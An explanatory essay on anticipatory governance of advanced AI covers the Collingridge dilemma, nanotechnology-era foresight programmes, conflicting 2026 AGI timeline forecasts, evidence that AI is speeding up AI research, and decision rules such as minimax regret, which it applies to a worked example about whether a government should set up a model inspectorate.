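# Anticipatory governance of advanced AI: how institutions plan for uncertain AGI timelines

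## What is anticipatory governance?

Anticipatory governance means building the ability to act on a technology before anyone knows what form it will take or when it will arrive. The idea developed around nanotechnology in the 2000s and, separately, among people who wanted governments to plan further ahead. Researchers now apply it to AI, and it is most relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.

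Suppose a government has to decide this year whether to set up an inspectorate to test the most capable AI models before release. Passing the law, recruiting staff and building secure test facilities will take about four years. If AGI is two years away, the inspectorate will open too late to examine the models that matter most. If AGI is twenty years away, the first inspectors will spend much of their careers on other work, and the test methods in the statute will be long out of date by the time AGI arrives. Waiting until the date becomes clear is also a choice, and a good one only if AGI is far off.

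The government has to rely on a timeline, which in this field means a probability distribution over the dates when a stated capability might arrive, not a single year. A forecaster might put 20% on the next three years, 50% on the next ten, and 15% on dates more than thirty years away. Two forecasters can agree on the median year and still disagree about the inspectorate, because that decision depends on how much probability falls in the first four years.

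### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The difficulty is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and will defend it. For example, millions of people were already driving cars when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s.

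Collingridge thought control was still possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. A large AI data centre has all four features. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) makes a related argument about AI infrastructure in general: governments should correct its problems before economies come to depend on it.

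Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations as a precaution, consumers use the extra supply, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. AGI timelines could work the same way. A company that expects AGI soon buys more computing power, which may bring AGI closer.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of experience, finds that regulators often managed better than Collingridge's argument would suggest. They could not calculate the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power well, but a few competent operators controlled the dangerous equipment, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists paused some early gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed them.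 The article acknowledges that a few decades without catastrophe may not prove much about rare disasters, and that the biologists may have been lucky. It places AI among the hard cases because the word covers so many capabilities and uses. That seems right for AI as people use it, but training the largest models looks somewhat more like nuclear power, since few companies can afford to do it.

A separate difficulty, the pacing problem, is that legislatures, agencies and courts work more slowly than engineers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this idea to generative AI, which companies released faster than governments could make policy, so many risks came to light only after wide deployment. Legislating faster would not solve Collingridge's problem, because lawmakers would still not know what rules to write. They could also take years to act even if they fully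 understood the harms.

Some scholars doubt that the gap needs closing. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, negligence and contract already covers most of what new technologies do. Legislators who act early, he writes, end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Large incumbents then shape the rules, and agencies struggle to update them. This is a strong objection to passing a detailed AGI statute now, but a much weaker one to hiring people who can test models or giving them a right to see companies' results, since neither step settles an answer in advance. Courts that develop the law case by case also usually need a harm that has already happened and a person who can sue over it, which works badly when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate.

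### Nanotechnology laboratories and the White House

The academic version of anticipatory governance comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and society shape each other. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that called for research on nanotechnology's social effects and for regular public input. The National Science Foundation then gave Arizona State University $6.2 million over five years for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, where David Guston and his colleagues made anticipatory governance their guiding idea. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible", and divides the work into three parts.

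The first is foresight. The Center's researchers wrote several plausible future scenarios for people to discuss and did not try to pick the most likely one. In one workshop, they worked through scenarios with a laboratory designing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the scientists changed the focus of their research as a result.

Public engagement involves lay people while a technology is still taking shape. In spring 2008 the Center ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in six places across the United States, on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston concluded that ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgements about a technology that barely exists yet, though he accepted that concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants were reasonable.

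Integration has social scientists work beside scientists and engineers, so that questions about purpose and harm come up during the research. One project trained ten doctoral students for twenty laboratory studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that some host scientists became more reflective about their work and changed how they did it.

Guston insists that the three parts depend on one another, because citizens need scenarios to deliberate about and engineers need to hear what citizens value. The evidence for the approach is less developed than the theory. It comes mostly from the Center's accounts of its own projects and concerns changes inside a laboratory or a meeting room. None of it shows that the approach changed how a technology developed. Guston says that the Center's job was to demonstrate these methods, and he asks who would run a citizens' forum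 to influence policy directly.

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he answered critics who had objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that researchers who worked closely with scientists would come to share their hubris. The objection about indistinctness applies at least as strongly to AGI, but the one about public ignorance applies less because many people now use AI themselves.

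Anticipatory governance's other source was government foresight. Leon Fuerth, who had worked in the Clinton-Gore White House, founded the Project on Forward Engagement in 2001 to bring systematic thinking about the future into US federal policy. He focused less on public deliberation than on connecting the people who study the future with the people who make decisions. *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades* (Fuerth and Faber, 2012) made dozens of specific proposals for using foresight in policy, getting agencies to act together, and catching and correcting errors before they become disasters. Governments have to build such habits deliberately, and Fuerth observed in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News* that a new administration organises itself between election and inauguration, when the mood is one of certitude and few people want open questions.

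The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since combined parts of both lines in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which science ministers welcomed in April 2024. The framework has five elements: guiding values, foresight, public and stakeholder engagement, adaptive regulation and international cooperation. It came more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In its notice for a session on *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance*, the OECD acknowledges that generative AI "took many by surprise".

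### Preparing without a date

Guston stresses that anticipation is different from prediction. His main historical example is the atomic bomb, which he discusses in detail in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger* (Guston, 2012). The chemist Frederick Soddy was writing about "atomic energy" by 1903. In 1914 he warned his students that it could serve evil as well as good, although he did not know what mechanism would release it. H. G. Wells dedicated a novel about atomic war to one of Soddy's books. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and wanted to keep it secret because Wells had shown him where it might lead. In 1939 he contacted Einstein about a letter to President Roosevelt.

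Michael Polanyi, an eminent chemist, later argued that nobody can prepare for the results of science because nobody can predict them. As evidence, he recalled that on a radio programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic explosion, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a practical use for relativity. Guston checked the transcript and found that Polanyi had been talking about a different part of Einstein's theory. Polanyi had also been among the first to hear of Szilard's idea. Guston's broader reply is that preparing requires much less than predicting. He compares research to a jigsaw puzzle: once enough orange and black pieces are face up, it is time to ask what to do if the picture turns out to be a tiger.

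The story supports that narrow point well, since Soddy was about thirty years early and had no date. It is much weaker evidence that anticipation is beneficial. Guston chose the story knowing how it ended, and people rarely tell stories about imagined weapons that were never built. Soddy failed to convince the public or most of his colleagues. Szilard did act on what he foresaw, and helped start the American bomb project.

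### One decision handled four ways

The inspectorate shows how anticipatory governance differs from related approaches. A government that relies on prediction would commission the best forecast it could get. If the middle estimate for AGI were ten years away, it would save money by waiting until year six to start work. Because this plan depends on a single estimate, the government would have nothing ready if AGI came early.

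Under the precautionary principle, officials act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof of it. The strict form of the principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. The government would forbid companies to train models beyond a certain capability until they could show that the models were safe. This policy doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it covers an early arrival if the ban holds. But society gives up the benefits of those models while the ban lasts, and it may be hard to agree on what evidence should end it. Guston places anticipatory governance between "doing" and "banning", a middle ground that includes licences, liability, standards, treaties and codes of conduct.

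Under adaptive regulation, the government passes a modest law now and expects to revise it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) describe the usual tools in *Governing rapid technological change*, a survey of European experts. Lawmakers write rules about effects instead of particular technologies, let firms try out products under supervision in "regulatory sandboxes", and add sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless they renew it. The inspectorate might begin with voluntary tests and a review every two years. The government would then revise the rules to fit the evidence, provided that someone could collect it and that reviews every two years were frequent enough.

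A government practising anticipatory governance would start from several possible futures, such as AGI arriving in two years, in ten, or not within thirty. Officials would ask what preparations they would want to have made for each. A dozen skilled testers, a legal right to see companies' test results and a draft emergency bill would help in nearly all of them, so the government would put those in place this year. It would also write down which signs should lead it to set up a full inspectorate, such as a model that can do a research engineer's job unaided for a month. A citizens' panel would discuss which risks justify holding back a useful product. Some of the testers would work alongside the companies' engineers during training. The testers could still sit underused for years, or be far too few if AGI came in two years.

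These approaches overlap in practice. The OECD counts adaptive regulation as part of anticipatory governance, and a forecast still helps officials judge how many testers to hire.

### What counts as AGI

A plan with triggers assumes that officials would recognise AGI when it arrived. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Others use the term for AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, or at nearly everything a person can do. The date of AGI's arrival can differ by years depending on the definition.

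Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could publish AGI dates a decade apart because they define AGI differently. Suppose that three years from now an AI system can do any job that a person does at a computer, as well as a competent professional. AGI has then arrived under a definition limited to intellectual tasks. Under a definition based on economically valuable work, it won't arrive until there are good robots if physical jobs such as nursing, farming and plumbing count for enough of that work. Some people would also require that AI is doing the work, not just able to do it, and firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. Others would require that the system match the best human experts, or that it have no obvious weaknesses.

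How AGI is defined has practical consequences for lawmakers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that when one name covers many different capabilities, debate turns into arguments about definitions, and rules cover the wrong activities or leave out ones they should cover. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Companies could similarly evade a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" by arguing that their latest model did not qualify. The term also has political uses. Ojanen and colleagues observe that leading AI companies often invoke a race to AGI, and that such talk frequently serves to limit oversight.

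### Founding charters

A founding charter is a document or legal purpose that an organisation adopts early to guide decisions its founders cannot foresee. It counts as an anticipatory tool because it lets founders settle their aims in advance. The founders of an AI company can state whom the company exists to benefit and what it should give up for safety before they know when AGI will come, which company will be ahead, or how much money will be at stake.

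A company's promise to put the public first is subject to a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Founders have the best chance of securing the promise at the start, when they know least about what it will require. A young company has few investors and little revenue, so the promise costs it almost nothing. Ten years later the same promise may cost billions, and many more people have a reason to resist it.

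A company charter is only a partial tool for anticipatory governance. The OECD lists guiding values first among its five elements, but adds that people must debate those values in the context of each technology, whereas a few founders can write a charter without consulting anyone. Charters are also hard to reconcile with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, because a charter that the company can easily change protects nobody. The natural compromise is to fix the goals, such as who should benefit, and leave the means, such as products or safety tests, for later. But such general wording leaves most of the interpretation to whoever runs the company when a hard decision arises, and those people will be under the commercial pressure that the founders wrote the charter to withstand.

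## How uncertain is the date of AGI?

Forecasters who published estimates in 2026 expect AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread exists because they are predicting different events, but much of it remains among forecasters who are predicting nearly the same event.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has some of the earliest dates that come with a clear definition. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.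 In August, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark the prediction right or wrong. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) noted that leaders of the main AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

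Expert panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting on shorter-range questions. Under the survey's strict definition of AGI, a commercial system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

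The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so their overall median falls some years after 2050.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected other forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April review from the research organisation RAND. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Their median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

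The table compares dates from the same people for different events, and from different people for the same or a similar event.

| What varies | Earlier date | Later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event (AI researchers, 2023) | 2047: every task | 2116: full automation of labour | 69 years |
| Event (panel experts, 2026) | 2030: software tasks of eight hours, with 80% success | 2050: AGI | 20 years |
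| Event (panel superforecasters, 2026) | 2028: the same software tasks | 2047: AGI | 19 years |
| Forecasters (identical event) | 2047: superforecasters | 2050: experts | 3 years |
| Forecasters (similar event) | About 2028: Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts | 2050: panel experts, AGI | About 22 years |

The panel's AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

The same people give dates decades apart when asked about different events. But differences in definition cannot explain the last row. Outdoing top experts at virtually everything is harder than passing the panel's test of skill, but the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. The panel's conditions about price, commercial release and majority agreement would add some delay. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind. Neither difference seems large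 enough to explain a gap of two decades.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Forecasters who extrapolate trends choose a measure of AI ability, fit a curve to it and see when the curve reaches a given level. A popular measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. The best model's horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026 and just over three hours on 8 May.

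A forecast that extrapolates the trend in time horizons also needs a threshold for full automation of programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what that threshold is, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards.

Some forecasters now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Suppose that engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and that the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. After two years the excess is 8, so engineers work nine times as fast. If full automation corresponds to a factor of 33 rather than nine, it takes two more doublings and arrives a year later. The forecast date therefore depends on a threshold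 that forecasters have to guess. It also depends on the starting figure, which often comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

The underlying tests also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into training data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

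Surveys draw on people who know the technology well but have no track record of predicting AGI. The RAND review cites an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. The wording of the question matters even more. The two questions that produced the dates 2047 and 2116 differed mainly in that one described tasks and the other occupations. The review attributes the gap partly to economic deployment, but both questions asked what machines could feasibly do, not what employers would adopt. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and always showing the range of responses, which would make the headline date later and less precise.

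Forecasting platforms react faster than surveys, and Metaculus has a good record on short-range questions. But someone must eventually be able to settle each question, so platforms define "AGI" as a list of checkable achievements. These are usually easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Where real money is at stake, bettors may have to leave it tied up for decades. That keeps trading volumes low, and wealthy participants with stakes in AI companies could manipulate prices.

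A different family of models starts from computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to match benchmarks based on the human brain, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that produces better AI, which then does a larger part. His results depend heavily on how quickly AI can substitute for human researchers. According to the RAND review, nobody independent has properly tested these models, although they influence investment and policy.

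The AI Futures Project's model belongs to this family. The group estimated from a METR study that, by November 2026, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also could not determine why its model had gone wrong.

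Scenario writers describe a possible future in detail to bring out its consequences. For one set of AI scenarios, the think tank CFG began by listing 25 factors that could shape the technology. To produce *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a story period by period, threw it away and wrote it again, using trends, wargames and expert comments. Readers took the title for a firm prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median later than the most likely year is normal when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

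RAND's reviewers want officials to treat every forecast more like a scenario in defence planning, and to prepare for contingencies whose probability is still disputed. Language models drafted most of the reviewers' document in late 2025, and researchers checked and revised it. The subject moves so fast that the authors were still adding new developments during peer review.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

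The shortest timelines depend on the feedback loop. If AI substantially accelerates AI research, past trends will underestimate what comes next.

The most direct evidence is the METR study behind the November forecasts. Over 11 weeks, METR examined performance data, computing use and staff surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

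Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it adopted "reasoning" models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with comments into late 2026, the online critic nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on a combined benchmark index also roughly doubled in speed around 2024, when OpenAI introduced such models. Nobody credited AI assistants then, because they were too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, so perhaps the same technique reached Anthropic late. This seems a good explanation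 of the initial jump, and METR also thought that factors other than AI assistants probably mattered more in late 2025. It is less clear that it explains the pace a year later.

A second source of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

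gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this may be a backlog clearing. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated human research in a single model around March 2026 and quickly trained larger ones with computing power it already had. That explanation needs no help from AI researchers, and Cotra and Denain's data fit it about as well as they fit an AI-driven acceleration.

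It is also unclear how closely a fall in loss tracks useful ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader capability indexes show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which loss does not capture.

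The evidence supports some speed-up at Anthropic, and METR tentatively attributes most of it to AI. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it does not yet show that AI is supplying the ideas. How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from new ideas rather than from running more experiments, which researchers also disagree about.

### What more evidence can and cannot settle

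Several of these questions should become easier to answer within about a year. If OpenAI's fall in loss came from a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. METR or others could repeat the Anthropic study elsewhere, preferably with fewer redactions.

Other disagreements look like deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model used to produce them. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They also describe a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued about AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially. This suggests that a lack of data was not the only reason they disagreed, since that much argument should otherwise have brought them closer.

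The date of AGI is uncertain partly because past evidence can't show whether a trend will continue beyond what has been observed. Forecasters can accept all of METR's time-horizon measurements so far and still disagree about whether the trend indicates how soon AGI will arrive. Those who think that long, messy projects are just many short tasks joined together will believe it does, while those who think that such projects require a different kind of ability will not.

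The speed of adoption is also disputed. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If adoption is slow, a technical forecast of AGI by 2030 and an economist's forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The date also depends on decisions that people have not yet made. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want companies and governments to slow development deliberately, but their forecast assumes that nobody does. People won't learn from better benchmarks whether the forecasters will succeed, which is one reason to plan for a range of dates.

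### Do interested parties set the dates?

Some critics object that AGI forecasts serve the people who make them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises and collapses fairly quickly, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the distant future. Because no one can check such a promise now, it can keep attracting money and attention for years. A technology with no precise purpose can also survive disappointments that would end support for a narrower one.

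Belsunces Gonçalves connects this to venture capital, which profits from companies that have no earnings yet but might grow enormously. Investors need a story about the future, the story attracts money, and the money makes the story more believable. If a transformation seems inevitable and close, rivals hurry, regulation looks obsolete, and private companies appear to be the natural guardians of humanity's future. This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, in which planners' forecasts of growth help produce it.

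The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made an earlier version of this complaint when writing about nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised what he called speculative ethics, in which a writer begins with "if" a remote technology becomes possible and goes on to what we must "then" do about it. The writer ends up treating a mere possibility as something that requires a response now. Nordmann thought ethical attention was scarce and that this habit wasted it on imaginary problems at the expense of present ones.

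His warning applies well to a government that neglects fraud or unsafe chatbots because it is preoccupied with superintelligence. It applies less well to the feedback loop, because METR is testing systems that exist. An unlikely harm can also justify some attention if it would be large enough, as long as people remember that it is unlikely.

The charge of self-interest is serious, since company leaders raise money on the expectation of AGI. That is a reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Anyone can test a prediction with a stated event and date, whoever made it. So the criticism is fair when applied to "AGI 2027" without a definition, but mostly not when applied to the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027. That group also uses its dates to argue for a pause, so short timelines do not always support the deregulation that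 Belsunces Gonçalves fears. Short timelines can still influence policy for a year or more before anyone finds out whether they were right.

### How past forecasts fared

AGI forecasts for future dates can't be scored yet, so the track record mostly concerns narrower predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who writes about AGI and had argued that it might come by 2030, also underestimated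 progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% that September.

According to Todd, company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they said something would take six months, it usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for prominent forecasters. By September it had marked four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately selects the loudest claims. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right.

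In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the predicted transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting inside 2027. That is a fairly small error so far for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, although its most dramatic predictions have yet to be tested.

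Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

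## How can an institution plan without settling on a date?

An institution that cannot settle on a date can compare plans instead. It works out how each plan would fare if AGI came early and if it came late, then looks for one with acceptable results in both cases. At least four methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much the planner has to know about how likely each case is.

An invented example shows how they work. Take the government that is deciding whether to set up an inspectorate, and suppose it has three plans:

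| Plan | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build capacity: hire a few testers, secure a legal right to companies' test results, draft an emergency bill | 40 | 5 |
| Restrict now: forbid companies to train models above a set capability | 20 | 60 |

"Early" means within four years, before a full inspectorate could open. The units are arbitrary and combine harm, money and lost benefits. Waiting causes no loss if AGI comes late, because the government then has time to catch up.

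The government should first discard any plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that nearly all researchers agree on this step. It would rule out a plan that cost 70 early and 10 late, because building capacity costs less in both cases. All three plans in the table remain. Dominitz and Manski say there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining plans, but no single best one.

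### Expected cost

The most familiar method needs a probability, p, that AGI comes early. The government multiplies each plan's early cost by p and its late cost by 1 − p, adds the two, and picks the plan with the lowest total:

- Waiting costs 100p.
- Building capacity costs 40p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 + 35p.
- Restricting costs 20p + 60(1 − p), which is 60 − 40p.

At p = 0.2 the totals are 20, 12 and 52, so the government should build capacity. Building capacity remains the cheapest plan for any p from about 0.08 to 0.73. A fuller version would include a cost for every possible arrival year and weight each cost by that year's probability, but the procedure is the same.

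Given these costs, an official who puts the chance of early arrival at 10% would choose the same plan as one who puts it at 70%. Only people near the extremes would choose differently. Someone who put the chance at 90% would restrict at once, and someone who put it at 5% would wait.

The government can use the same arithmetic to work out how much a better forecast is worth. A new study that moves its estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth nothing, because the government would build capacity at either estimate. If it knew for certain whether AGI would come early, it would restrict in the early case and wait in the late one, and its expected loss at p = 0.2 would fall from 12 to 4. At that probability, no forecast is worth more than 8 units.

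But the government may have no probability p to use, because under deep uncertainty its advisers cannot agree on one. Averaging their guesses may only hide the disagreement.

### Minimax regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing a plan without using probabilities. A plan's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for what actually happened. The institution finds each plan's largest possible regret and picks the plan for which that figure is smallest.

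If AGI comes early, the best plan is to restrict, at a cost of 20, so waiting has a regret of 80 and building capacity a regret of 20. If AGI comes late, the best plan is to wait, at no cost, so building capacity has a regret of 5 and restricting a regret of 60. Building capacity is again the best choice because its largest regret is 20, compared with 60 for restricting and 80 for waiting.

Savage was responding to Abraham Wald, who had studied a rule that compares plans only by their worst outcomes. Wald's rule also favours capacity here, since capacity's worst cost is 40, against 100 and 60 for the other plans. The two rules can disagree when one future is terrible whatever anyone does. Suppose that one plan costs 100 in a terrible future and nothing in a mild one, while another costs 95 and 60. Wald's rule picks the second plan, which saves 5 in the terrible future but costs 60 more in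 the mild one. Savage's rule picks the first. This matters for AGI because some people think that an arrival next year would go badly under any policy, and a government that followed Wald's rule would choose its plan by that future alone.

Climate researchers have applied Savage's rule on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and economy from parts in the published literature. The researchers derived policies from these models, then ranked them by their largest regret across many possible futures. They found that guarding against a wrong model required faster cuts in emissions.

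Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but the planner still has to decide which futures to include, and a far-fetched one counts as much as a likely one. A government that left out the early arrival of AGI would conclude that it should wait. Dominitz and Manski warn against such false certainty, and also against including so many possibilities that the planner ignores credible evidence. They offer no formula for balancing the two risks.

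### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which is more a process than a rule. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis that starts from a best estimate of the future. Planners say what result they would accept, then use a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says that the aim is better decisions, and that chasing better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

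The method has already been used once in AI policy. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of scenarios, varying how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. He scored each package on growth, inequality, regret and how often it reached its goals. Whatever the policy goal, all the best packages strongly rewarded improvements to processes that firms had already automated. They differed on whether to encourage firms to automate new tasks, and the right choice depended on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

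This result is useful because it separates a choice that can be made now from one that needs more evidence. But all of Sytsma's futures come from a single economic model, so his favoured policy could still fail if the model is wrong about something he did not vary. A plan's success rate also depends on which scenarios the researcher generated. If half of them have slow automation, the researcher has in effect given slow automation a probability of one half.

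### When the warning comes too late

A stress test would soon show that the government's plans rely on a timely warning. Building capacity costs only 40 in the early case because the testers notice what is coming and the legislature passes the emergency bill. If the warning arrives too late to use, capacity costs 90. The table shows how this affects the plan.

| Warning in the early case | Capacity's early cost | Range of p in which capacity is cheapest | Capacity's largest regret |
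|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 40 | 0.08 to 0.73 | 20 |
| Usable half the time | 65 | 0.13 to 0.55 | 45 |
| Too late | 90 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 70 |

Without usable warning, the plan that suited almost everyone is best only between 0.33 and 0.44. Below that range the government might as well wait, and above it the government should restrict. Minimax regret now also favors restricting immediately, because the largest regret from doing so, 60, is lower than for any other option. Preparation of this kind therefore depends on somebody seeing AGI coming and somebody with power acting on the warning.

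A planner using robust decision making would try to repair the plan. The government could place some testers inside the companies and give them standing power to halt a training run for 30 days. If the new plan cost 45 with good warning, 50 without it and 12 in the late case, it would cost no more than 50 in any of the three futures, unlike all of the original plans.

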